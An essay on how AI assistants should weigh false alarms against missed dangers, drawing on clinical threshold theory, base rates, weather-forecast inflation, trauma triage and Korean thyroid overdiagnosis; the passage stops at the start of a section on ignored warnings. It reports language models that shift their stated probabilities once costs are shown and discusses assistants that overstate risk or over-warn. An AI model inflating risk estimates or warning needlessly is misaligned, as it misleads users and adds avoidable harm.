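# Should an AI assistant err toward alarm when a missed danger costs more than a false one?

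## How costs and odds set the point at which to warn

People ask AI assistants about symptoms, suspicious emails, combining medicines and other possible dangers, and the assistant rarely has enough information to be sure of the answer. It can err by warning when nothing is wrong or by reassuring when something is. Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, and the two seldom hurt the user equally. Doctors, weather forecasters and regulators faced the same problem decades before language models existed, and the standard way of handling it comes largely from medicine.

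Suppose a parent writes at midnight that a two-year-old has a temperature of 39 °C and is off her food, and asks whether to drive to the hospital. For simplicity, assume the assistant can reply only "go now" or "this can wait", and that the child has either a serious infection or an ordinary virus. That leaves four outcomes. "Go now" is a right warning if she has a serious infection and a false alarm if she has a virus, in which case the family spends the night in a waiting room. "This can wait" is a missed danger if she has a serious infection and correct reassurance if she has a virus.

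### From two costs to one threshold

Write p for the probability that the danger is real, c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and c_FN for the cost of a missed danger (a "false negative"). Let the two right replies cost nothing. Warning then costs something only when the child is well, which happens with probability 1 − p, so over many such nights the average cost of warning is (1 − p) × c_FP. Reassuring costs something only when she is seriously ill, so its average cost is p × c_FN. Warning is at least as cheap when

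(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

warn when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same comparison of expected costs for a choice between acting and holding back. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + k), so people only have to decide how many wasted nights they would accept to avoid one missed case of meningitis.

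Suppose the assistant puts the child's chance of serious infection at 5%, and a false alarm has a cost of 1. Warning then costs 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 on average. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, reassuring costs 0.05 × 20 = 1.00 on average, so the assistant should warn. If a miss is only ten times as bad, reassuring costs 0.50, and the assistant should not send the child in. The chance of infection above which the assistant should warn is 1/11, or 9.1%, at 10:1, 1/21, or 4.8%, at 20:1, and about 1% at 100:1. Two people who agree on the child's chance of infection can therefore disagree about whether to make the drive, because they differ on how bad a miss would be. At 20:1 the two options cost nearly the same for this child, so a small error in the estimate could change the advice but would do little harm on average.

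*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in Burkina Faso, traces the clinical version of this rule to a 1975 paper by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. It notes that the rule covers decisions such as referring a patient as well as treatment. The threshold can be low or high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but wants to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

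Five years later, Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added a third option, running a test, which replaces the single threshold with two. Below the lower threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the upper one the doctor treats without testing, and between them the doctor tests first. An assistant can also test, by asking whether the child is hard to wake or telling the parent what to look for in an hour. The real midnight question is therefore less stark than the version with only two replies, though the assistant must still weigh the same costs and odds once it has no more questions to ask.

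A correct warning also has a cost, because the ill child's family has its night disrupted too. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) accounts for this in the clinical model by assigning a value to each of the four outcomes and taking differences. The benefit of treatment is how much better off it leaves a sick patient, and the harm is how much worse off it leaves a healthy one. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), the same expression as before. The cost of a missed danger is therefore the difference a warning would have made, which may be much less than the total damage from the disease. If the parent would look in at two o'clock and go to the hospital then anyway, the miss delays treatment by two hours, which is still a serious delay for some infections.

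Djulbegovic and colleagues also insist that probabilities and values be independent, and they warn against counting outcomes twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. A similar error can arise in the fever case. If p is the chance of a serious infection, the harm of a miss must be averaged over all missed infections, including those that a doctor would have caught in time the next morning. Pairing that p with the harm of the worst case makes reassurance look more dangerous than it is.

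### What the base rate does to warnings

Before the assistant knows anything particular about the child, its best estimate of p is the base rate, the share of all such cases in which the danger is real. This rate varies widely with who is asking. Verbakel, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2013), in *How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections*, gathered seven datasets covering 11,023 children in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands. The dataset closest to the midnight parent's situation covers 506 young Dutch children whose families contacted an after-hours doctors' service about a fever. Of these children, 4.0% had a serious infection (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 5.7%), so the 5% in the worked example is plausible. The rate may well be lower among children whose parents ask an assistant, since many of those parents would probably not have contacted a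 doctor.

When the base rate is low, even an accurate adviser can give more false alarms than right warnings. If 100 of 10,000 children (1%) are seriously ill, an adviser that is right about 95% of the ill children and 95% of the well ones will warn the parents of 95 ill children and 495 well ones (5% of 9,900). Of those 590 warnings, 95 are right, so the predictive value of a warning (the share of warnings that are right) is 16%. Even an adviser that was right about 99% of both groups would give as many false alarms as right warnings.

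The table applies the same 95% adviser to four of the base rates that Verbakel and colleagues report. The last column gives the cost ratio at which warning every family would cost the same as reassuring every family, if the adviser knew only the base rate.

| Children | Base rate of serious infection | Warnings that are right | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acutely ill, mainly ambulatory care, Belgium | 0.8% | 13% | 124:1 |
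| Fever, after-hours doctors' service, Netherlands | 4.0% | 44% | 24:1 |
| Fever, emergency department, Netherlands | 12.3% | 73% | 7:1 |
| Signs of possible meningitis, emergency department, Netherlands | 43.8% | 94% | 1.3:1 |

Real tools often do worse than the imaginary adviser. *Should all acutely ill children in primary care be tested*, a randomised trial of a blood test, cites a decision rule for family doctors that caught every serious infection and cleared 81% of the children without one. The rule puts about a fifth of acutely ill children in the higher-risk group. If 1% of the children had a serious infection, about one in twenty of its warnings would be right.

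None of this proves that the adviser warns too much. At a cost ratio of 20:1 the threshold is 4.8%, so warnings issued right at that threshold should be wrong about nineteen times in twenty. A parent who accepts the ratio also accepts those false alarms. The formula is based on the assumption that parents will keep heeding such an adviser, but whether they do is a separate question.

### Sliding along the curve

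Two rates describe how often an adviser errs. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases in which it warns, and specificity is the share of safe cases in which it reassures. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) observed that both rates are fixed for a test with only two possible results, but that when a test gives results on a continuous scale, the doctor can choose a cutoff to suit the aim. An estimated probability is such a scale. Each cutoff gives the adviser one sensitivity and one specificity, and this pair is its operating point.

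A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every possible operating point, with the share of dangerous cases caught on the vertical axis and the share of safe cases flagged on the horizontal. An adviser that warned at random would trace the diagonal, and one that ranked every ill child above every well child would reach the top left corner. The further the curve bows above the diagonal, the better the adviser's discrimination, which is its ability to rank dangerous cases above safe ones. Better information or a better model raises the curve. Moving the threshold only moves the adviser along its existing curve, so telling an assistant to lean toward alarm does not make it better at distinguishing ill children from well ones.

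The costs and the base rate together determine the best operating point on the ROC curve. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) states that the slope of the curve at that point equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, multiplied by the odds against the danger. At the Dutch after-hours base rate of 4%, the odds against are 24 to 1. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the slope should be 2.4, so flagging another 1% of the well children is worthwhile only if it also catches at least another 2.4% of the ill ones. ROC curves are usually steep at first and then flatten, so adding warnings is worthwhile at first but may eventually do much more harm than good.

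A tool from British general practice shows how many false alarms a low threshold for warning can cause. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, sorts ill children under five into green, amber and red according to their symptoms. Clark, Cannings-John and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of the NICE traffic light system in children*, checked the colours of 6,703 such children against hospital records for the following week. Only 17 had a hospital diagnosis of serious illness. Treating red alone as a warning caught 10 of the 17, a sensitivity of 58.8%, with a specificity of 68.5%. Treating amber as a warning too caught all 17, but specificity fell to 5.7%. Among the children with fever, for whom NICE designed the tool, specificity was 3.0%.

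Warning on red signs alone gives 2,106 false alarms, and warning on red or amber gives 6,303. Including amber finds seven more ill children but adds 4,197 false alarms, or about 600 for each child. If doctors sent every flagged child to hospital, including amber would make sense only to someone who thinks a miss is at least 600 times as bad as a needless referral. Red and amber together caught all 17 ill children, but random warnings at the same rate would have caught about 16. These figures are rough because there were only 17 cases, the records lacked several red signs such as neck stiffness, and NICE allows doctors to send amber children home with advice on what to watch for. Still, Clark and colleagues judged the tool unsuitable for general practice, and it is hard to see how any choice of threshold would have made it suitable.

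### A lower threshold or a higher probability

Everything so far assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that the danger is real in 20% of the cases where the adviser states a 20% risk. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) points out that a forecaster who always quotes the base rate is perfectly calibrated, yet such a forecaster doesn't discriminate at all. Conversely, a well-calibrated adviser that doubled its stated odds in every case would lose its calibration but still rank the cases exactly as before.

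Erring toward alarm can mean warning at a lower probability of danger, which the formula supports whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. It can also mean stating a higher probability than the evidence warrants. The formula doesn't support that, because the threshold already accounts for how bad each error is, and p is supposed to describe the child.

Weather forecasts are a well-measured example of the second practice, or at least of its result. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of the American channel's forecasts with recorded rain at 42 locations. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Its forecasts from 40% to 90% were sound. Cook (2012), in *Accuracy versus perceived accuracy*, explains such inflation by blame, since people resent the forecaster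 for unexpected rain but hardly notice an unexpectedly dry day. Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us?* credits that account to the writer Nate Silver. Bickel and Kim, who worked with one of the channel's meteorologists, suspected an editing tool that treated every forecast below 30% as more or less the same "dry" day, though both explanations could be true.

The reason a forecast overstates the chance of rain makes no difference to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose getting wet is ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, so this person should take one only if the chance of rain is above 9.1%. The true chance is 5.5%, so they should leave the umbrella at home, but a forecast of 20% leads them to take it.

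The distortion is easy to calculate when the rule is stated in odds. With a cost ratio of k, warning is right when the odds of danger are at least 1 to k. If an adviser multiplies the true odds by m before anyone applies the rule, this has the same effect as replacing k with m × k. Raising 5.5% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 4.3, so the umbrella carrier with a 10:1 ratio behaves like someone with a ratio of 43:1. If an assistant inflates the odds tenfold because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and then also applies the 10:1 threshold, it counts the same asymmetry twice. It will warn at a true probability of about 1%, as if a miss were a hundred times as bad.

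Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, made this case against American regulators, who based cancer rules on a "plausible upper bound" for each risk instead of a best estimate. They argued that if society dreads cancer more than other deaths, it should give more weight to preventing cancer deaths and leave the risk estimates alone. They showed that small exaggerations compound quickly. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and each is set at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times too high. Uneven exaggeration is worse because it can reverse the order of two dangers. If substance A is twice as risky as B, but analysts overstate A twofold and B tenfold, B will look more dangerous and attract the stricter rule. An assistant that exaggerated unfamiliar hazards more than familiar ones would mislead its users in the same way.

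When the probability of harm is itself uncertain, only its average matters for a single choice in which the person either gets cancer or does not, so the uncertainty doesn't justify rounding up. Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two chemicals. One carries a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The other is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second sounds scarier, but its average risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half that of the first. Choosing the first because it sounds safer doubles the risk of cancer.

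*Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?*, a paper in medical ethics, rejects the precautionary principle as a rule for making decisions and defends it as a guide to what doctors should believe. When one person makes a single decision, building caution into the belief can work. Multiplying the odds of danger by ten and then acting at 50% produces the same choices as an honest estimate with a threshold of 9.1%, because both methods allow only once for a miss being worse than a false alarm. The problem arises when someone else uses the adjusted number. A parent who reads "about a one in three chance of something serious" can't tell that the assistant began at 5% and already made that allowance, and will reasonably make it again.

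If an assistant says only "go to the hospital now", the reader can't tell whether it has a low threshold for warning or an inflated estimate of the danger. To separate the two, Yamin and colleagues first ask a model for a probability based on the evidence alone. They then present the same evidence with the costs included and ask for both a probability and a decision. The costs may change the decision but shouldn't change the probability. In the small models they tested, the probability often changed.

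## The case for leaning toward alarm

The threshold formula favours alarm only when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. If needless hospital trips were worse than missed infections, an assistant using the same formula would reassure nearly everyone. People who want advisers to lean toward alarm argue that, for most of the hazards people ask about, a miss is many times worse than a false alarm, so a good adviser's warnings will often be wrong. The best-known argument for this comes from evolutionary medicine, where researchers try to explain why healthy bodies so often respond to threats that aren't there.

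### Why a well-set alarm is usually wrong

Coughing, vomiting, pain and panic protect the body, but they often start when there is no danger, and doctors can usually suppress them with drugs without doing harm. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argued that we should expect this of a well-designed defence. His example is an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certain it is a lion. Fleeing uses 300 kilocalories, while staying put when a predator attacks means a loss of 300,000 on average. If flight gives complete protection, the impala does best to flee whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 300/300,000, or one in a thousand. At that threshold, there is no lion in 999 of every 1,000 flights.

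This is the threshold formula again, with a cost ratio of 999:1 because even a successful flight uses 300 kilocalories. Nesse calls the result the smoke detector principle, since most households accept false alarms in order to be warned of a real fire. On his website, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that he "could not at first believe" the calculations.

The figure of 999 applies only to noises at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the overall share of false alarms also depends on how common lions are and how well the impala can tell them from other animals. Nesse works through several cases with a standard model in which harmless and dangerous cues follow overlapping bell curves. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, measures how easily the two kinds of cue can be told apart.

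| Cost ratio | Cues that are real dangers | Gap between curves | Dangers that set off the defence | Harmless cues that set it off | Responses that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 50% | 2 | 98.6% | 57.9% | 37% |
| 1,000:1 | 50% | 2 | 99.9996% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 1,000:1 | 10% | 2 | 99.96% | 91.3% | 89% |
| 1,000:1 | 10% | 4 | 99.93% | about 21% | 65% |

Nesse writes that the better discrimination in the last row improves things only a little, and that harmless cues set off the defence as often as before. But his own 65% is possible only if the response to harmless cues falls from 91% to about 21%, the figure in the table. An animal with sharper hearing could drop more than three quarters of its false alarms while missing seven dangers in 10,000 instead of four. This helps the case for alarm because a capable adviser can keep misses very rare without warning nearly everyone.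 Nesse (2018) also concludes in *The smoke detector principle* that more information allows fewer false alarms without reducing safety.

The argument is less one-sided for defences that come in degrees, such as fever and coughing. A body can't hit the ideal level of defence exactly, so it should aim high if falling short does much more damage than overshooting by the same amount. But a very high fever can cause seizures, and severe diarrhoea can kill through loss of fluid, so in those cases Nesse expects the body to do better by stopping a little short of the ideal. Whether to lean toward more defence depends on whether damage rises faster below the ideal level or above it.

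Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, applied similar reasoning to human judgement. They proposed that when one kind of error repeatedly harmed our ancestors more than the other, natural selection favoured minds that make the less harmful error more often. Such a bias may increase the number of mistakes and still reduce the total harm. The direction of the bias depends on which error is worse. Engineers bias fire alarms toward false alarms, but scientists usually treat a false discovery as worse than a missed one and set their statistical tests accordingly. Johnson (2013) adds that the conditions for this kind of bias are common to a wide range of decisions, because one error is often more harmful than the other and nobody knows the probabilities precisely.

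Haselton and Buss tested the theory on courtship, where they expected men to overestimate women's sexual interest and women to underestimate men's willingness to commit. In their first study, of 217 undergraduates, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.96. Men also saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at a party (3.70 against 3.39), but they did so for both men's and women's behaviour, which is odd if the bias exists to prevent missed chances with women. The ratings show that men and women disagree but don't show which sex is wrong, so they are weak evidence for a theory about errors, though the engineering argument doesn't depend on them.

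Leaning toward alarm doesn't depend on false beliefs. McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that a lower threshold for acting is normally enough, without an inflated estimate of the danger's probability. They make an exception when something prevents a mind from forming accurate beliefs. In that case, errors in the less harmful direction are better than random errors or errors in the more harmful direction. For example, someone who can't judge when an approaching object will arrive is better off expecting it too early.

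That exception could matter for language models. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models it tested stated poorly calibrated probabilities. But its remedy was to choose each model's decision threshold using cases that doctors had reviewed, which corrects the decisions without inflating the probabilities.

McKay and Efferson also show that the warning threshold drops sharply even when a miss is only a few times worse than a false alarm. The threshold is 50% when the two are equally bad and about 17% when a miss is five times worse. Making a miss 100 times worse lowers it by only another 16 percentage points. Someone can therefore favour a strong lean toward alarm without believing that misses are hundreds of times worse.

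### Ambulance crews and the 5% target

Some institutions have adopted this reasoning openly. American ambulance crews must choose whether to take an injured person to an ordinary hospital or to a trauma centre, which has specialist surgeons and equipment for severe injuries. Under-triage means taking a seriously injured patient to an ordinary hospital, and over-triage means taking someone with minor or moderate injuries to a trauma centre. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the targets as at most 5% under-triage and at most 35% over-triage. It justifies the gap by the deaths that under-triage can cause, whereas over-triage mainly wastes scarce resources. In a landmark study, seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres had 20% lower mortality in hospital, and 25% lower mortality over a year, than those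 treated elsewhere.

Suppose 132 of every 1,000 injured people have severe injuries. A system that only just met both targets would take 125 of them to a trauma centre and miss 7. It would also take 304 people who didn't need to be there, so about seven in ten arrivals would be false alarms.

The targets seem to owe more to professional judgement than to a calculation of costs. The Eastern Association for the Surgery of Trauma (2010) described the national scheme as resting on 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage. Both ranges have since tightened. According to Schellenberg in *Trauma Team Activation*, the American College of Surgeons defines under 5% as the acceptable rate of under-triage and monitors it at the centres it verifies, but only suggests that over-triage typically runs at 25–35%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* (2025) gives the Dutch limit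 on under-triage as 10% and reports no universal agreement on over-triage. Newgard, Hsia and colleagues wrote in *The trade-offs in field trauma triage* that nobody had rigorously evaluated an earlier pair of benchmarks, 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity, across broad populations.

Expert panels have been more explicit about which signs should send a patient to a trauma centre. *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Sasser, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) describes a panel that considered a type of accident as a possible criterion if at least 20% of the people in such accidents were severely injured. Where research was lacking, the panel relied on its members' opinions. Acting on a 20% chance makes sense if a miss is at least four times as bad as a needless trip. The 2021 panel dropped this test because predictive value changes with the base rate. It instead asked whether a sign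 was at least twice as common among the seriously injured as among others, or whether it met a minimum standard for telling the two groups apart.

Sasser and colleagues also report that, in a study of 11,892 patients, the revised 2006 criteria would have identified 1,423 fewer people for transport to a trauma centre but under-triaged 78. That is about 18 fewer trips for each patient missed, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 18 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. The people who run trauma systems lean toward alarm, but they accept some missed patients to avoid many unnecessary trips.

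In practice, triage leans toward alarm much less than the targets do. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues cite a review that found 14–34% under-triage and 12–31% over-triage, and half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) examined 281,268 injured adults in Ontario, 13.2% of them with severe injuries, and found 63.5% under-triage and 12.3% over-triage. New criteria coincided with an immediate 15.2% fall in the under-triage rate, which then rose by 2.4% a year. Despite the low over-triage rate, 52.9% of the patients who went straight to a trauma centre had only minor injuries, because minor injuries are far more common. Trauma centre staff who looked only at their own arrivals could conclude that crews were too cautious, even though most severely injured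 patients were going elsewhere.

The trauma figures also show how easily people can overstate the harm of a miss. At Schellenberg's centre, 16% of patients with major trauma did not trigger the full trauma team, but only 14% of that 16% died or needed emergency surgery or a procedure to stop bleeding. The official definition of major trauma uses a severity score, and several moderate injuries can add up to a high score in a patient who needs nothing urgent.

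Yamin, Kelly and colleagues note that hospital policies for stroke, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and acute heart problems, like those for trauma, deliberately tolerate false alarms to avoid missing emergencies.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Supporters of alarm can also argue that a false alarm leads to a second opinion, while false reassurance tends to prevent one. A family that drives to the hospital unnecessarily loses a night but learns from a doctor that the child is fine. A family that stays home because an assistant reassured it may not ask anyone else until the child is much worse, when it may be too late for treatment. In an Ontario study of 11,398 severely injured adults, cited by Sasser and colleagues, patients whom crews first took to an ordinary hospital had 24% higher odds of death, even though they were already under doctors' care.

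Nesse's view of medicine has the same structure. Because most of the body's alarms are false, a doctor who has checked for the real danger can usually suppress the pain or fever safely. The alarm can be oversensitive because a better-informed check follows it. Suppressing the alarm without that check can cause harm, as when a patient takes too much cough suppressant after surgery and develops pneumonia.

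The strength of this argument depends on the hazard. A parent may notice a missed danger when checking on the child again, while a false alarm may never be corrected if a person stops taking a useful medicine after a warning and doesn't tell a doctor. A second opinion can also be expensive or several hours' drive away.

The assistant may also be the user's only adviser. Someone who has no doctor, or is too embarrassed to ask a friend whether an online romance is a scam, may act on whatever the assistant says. A wrong reassurance is then more dangerous because nobody else will catch it. But a false alarm is also harder to correct, so this argument supports leaning toward alarm mainly when the warning tells the user how to find someone who can check it.

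An assistant often won't know how a user weighs the two errors. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues recommend that it should then ask or apply "a clearly stated safety-prioritized default". They think a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different cost ratios. They still argue for a default because a model given no priorities behaves as if it had some, and neither doctors nor patients chose them. Stating the default openly also lets a user who disagrees discount the advice.

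### If any tiny chance is enough

The hardest objection is that the argument has no obvious stopping point. McKay and Efferson show that the belief needed to justify action can be "arbitrarily weak" if the costs are unequal enough. Their example is George Clooney deciding whether to approach women. If he needs only a 1% chance of success and 2% of women are receptive, he should approach every woman he meets, and 98% will turn him down. An adviser with a 1% threshold and a 2% base rate would likewise warn every user unless it had specific reasons to reassure them, and few people want medical advice like that. Nesse himself calls his principle a version of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

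One reply is that real harms are finite, and usually smaller than the worst case. Suppose a parent considers a child's death as bad as 100,000 wasted nights at the hospital. An assistant that used this ratio directly would send a child in when the risk of a serious infection was only one in 100,000. But Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, values a defence by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. If going in tonight would prevent a death in one of every hundred serious infections, and we ignore lesser harms, the ratio falls to 1,000:1 and the threshold rises to about 0.1%. This solves the problem of infinite stakes, but the threshold is still too low to be practical. Among the acutely ill Belgian children in the previous section, 0.8% had a serious infection, so the assistant would still send in every child unless it could rule one out.

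It also helps to count everything lost to each alarm. Nesse's example is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. If the parking space is worth $10 a day, the ban is worthwhile only if a parked car would cause more than $1 million of damage each time the hydrant was needed. Nesse suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. Adding up decades of lost parking doesn't change the daily comparison, but it makes a small daily cost harder to treat as zero. If an adviser gives false alarms no weight, its threshold is zero and it will warn about everything.

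This reply is strongest when alarms draw on the same scarce resource. Schellenberg cites a study that put the cost of over-triage above $130 million, and notes that in extreme cases the extra patients can overwhelm a trauma system until it can't care for people properly. False alarms then cause missed dangers, and each additional one does more harm than the last. The same would be true if users stopped heeding an assistant that warned too often. Where warnings take little effort and don't interfere with each other, the threshold for giving one may still be very low even after counting the harm of false alarms, and perhaps it should be. Nesse observes that sensible people wear a seatbelt even though it is unnecessary 999 times out of 1,000.

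False alarms can also carry a small risk of catastrophe. A family driving to the hospital at midnight might crash, and a child with a mild virus might catch something worse in the waiting room. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this point against strong forms of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. A rule against every step that might end in disaster also forbids the precautions, since they carry risks too. The philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the principle, answers that a usable version must not rule out the precaution it recommends, and that precautions should be in proportion to the threat. For an assistant, this means comparing the remote harms of raising an alarm with those of staying silent, and not giving a one-in-a-million danger extra weight because someone thought of it first.

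The last reply is to require some minimum evidence before warning. The 2021 trauma panel did something like this when it asked for signs that are at least twice as common among the seriously injured as among others. Such a rule stops an adviser from warning about dangers it has only imagined. It also guards against made-up precision, since few advisers can tell a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million. But if the base rate is already above the threshold, the rule leaves people who show no particular sign of danger without a warning that the formula calls for.

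Much of that conflict disappears if the assistant sets a separate threshold for giving each kind of advice. It can tell every parent of a feverish child which changes should send them to a hospital, because reading that takes a minute. Telling them all to go now would take up each family's night, so the assistant should do that only when there is some sign that the child is at more risk than most.

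## The case against leaning toward alarm

Supporters of alarm usually count only the harm from a false alarm that the user notices straight away, such as a wasted night in a waiting room. Critics can accept the threshold formula and still think this estimate is far too low. A needless trip also takes up staff time, may delay other patients, and sometimes leads to tests and treatment that do harm of their own. After enough needless trips, a family may stop acting on warnings at all. Leaving out these effects makes a missed danger look worse, relative to a false alarm, than it is, so the adviser warns too readily.

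The feverish child has a 5% chance of serious infection. If missing an infection is counted as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the advice is to go in. If a fuller count doubled the harm of a false alarm, the ratio would fall from 20:1 to 10:1, and the advice would change to staying at home.

### What obeyed false alarms cost

A family that goes to hospital for nothing occupies a nurse, a doctor and a bed that someone else may need. In *CARE-BENCH*, a test of how AI models advise patients, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) cite reviews that link crowded emergency departments with delayed care and worse outcomes. They infer that unnecessary advice to seek urgent care can add avoidable demand, though they don't estimate how much. The effect could be large because a popular assistant applies its threshold for recommending urgent care to everyone who asks. They cite a 2026 poll in which 32% of American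 adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and a study of Microsoft's Copilot in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when few clinics are open.

If even a few needless visits hurt someone as badly as a missed danger would, that limits the cost ratio, however terrible a miss is. Suppose one needless visit in every 1,000 does this, perhaps because a patient with a stroke waits too long. A thousand false alarms then do at least as much harm as one miss, so the ratio can't exceed 1,000:1. More generally, if the ratio was k before anyone counted this harm, and one false alarm in N causes it, the corrected ratio is

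k × N / (k + N)

If N is 1,000, a parent who counted only wasted nights and arrived at a ratio of 100,000:1 should use 990:1 instead, which raises the threshold from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. A parent who started at 20:1 should use 19.6:1, which barely changes the threshold. Rare side effects are therefore a stronger objection to very low thresholds than to higher ones.

Follow-up tests and treatment can do far more damage than the medical visit that led to them, as happened with thyroid cancer in South Korea. The national cancer screening programme that began there in 1999 didn't cover the thyroid, but clinics sold an ultrasound scan of the neck as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold in two decades while the death rate stayed flat. According to The ASCO Post's *South Korean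 Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, virtually all the tumours that screening found were papillary, and most tumours of that type never cause symptoms. Doctors call it overdiagnosis when a disease is real but would never have troubled the patient.

Almost all the patients had treatment anyway. About two-thirds had radical surgery and need replacement thyroid hormone for life. Insurance claims for more than 15,000 people who had surgery showed that 11% had hypoparathyroidism, a failure of the glands that control calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. In The ASCO Post's *Expect Questions From Patients*, H. Gilbert Welch, one of the three researchers, says that treating something harmless can lead to anxiety, expense and even death. The yearly economic burden of thyroid cancer in South Korea rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1,724 million in 2010, according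 to Medical Xpress' *Screening to blame for thyroid cancer 'epidemic' in South Korea* (2016).

*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used national insurance and death records to follow the whole adult population. It counted a complication only if the patient still needed care for one of those two conditions more than a month after surgery.

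| Year | New diagnoses | Patients with complications | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

Between 2006 and 2012, yearly thyroid cancer diagnoses rose by about 28,000 and complications by about 3,900, but deaths did not fall. Deaths could have stayed flat because better treatment offset a real rise in cancer, so Kang and colleagues also compared income groups. In 2012 the richest fifth of adults, who had the most scans, had 148 diagnoses per 100,000 and the poorest fifth had 85, yet the poorest fifth had the highest death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, which are harder to overdiagnose, richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths. This makes scanning a much better explanation for the rise in diagnoses than a true epidemic, though perhaps not a complete one. The American Thyroid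 Association notes that cancers found without screening also rose, by 18.7%, over the period of one Korean study. No randomised trial has shown that thyroid screening works, according to the review *Beyond Overdiagnosis*.

Thyroid cancer diagnoses fell after Korean doctors and journalists criticised the scans, which allows a rough test of whether cutting back on alarms led to more deaths. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 patients a year among those diagnosed in 2013, but 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They ask whether doctors had begun to overlook high-risk patients. Some of the rise occurred because doctors stopped diagnosing harmless tumours, which raises the death rate per diagnosed patient. By their figures, incidence fell by about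 45% between 2012 and 2015 and then held steady, which by itself would lift 0.76 to roughly 1.4. The study also followed the 2018 patients for two years at most, and the most advanced cancers kill early, so the later rates look worse than they would over a longer period. Earlier studies that Kim and colleagues cite found that thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population kept falling. Cutting back probably didn't cause many deaths, but these data can't rule out that doctors missed some dangerous cancers.

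The Korean experience also weakens the argument that a false alarm corrects itself because it leads to a second opinion. Here the second opinion was a biopsy. It confirmed that the tumour was cancer, but neither doctor nor patient could tell that it would have stayed harmless. A patient who had an unnecessary operation might well believe that the scan had saved her life. Such a warning is also hard to take back. Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, offered people with small thyroid tumours regular scans instead of surgery, and few accepted. Welch wants doctors to leave alone most small nodules they find by accident, and he thinks the public shouldn't search their own necks for lumps. An assistant that recommended such a search "just to be safe" could start the same sequence of tests and surgery without mentioning cancer.

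### What ignored warnings cost

So far the user has obeyed every warning. If some users don't, catching a danger isn't enough to prevent it:

share of dangers averted = sensitivity × share of warnings heeded

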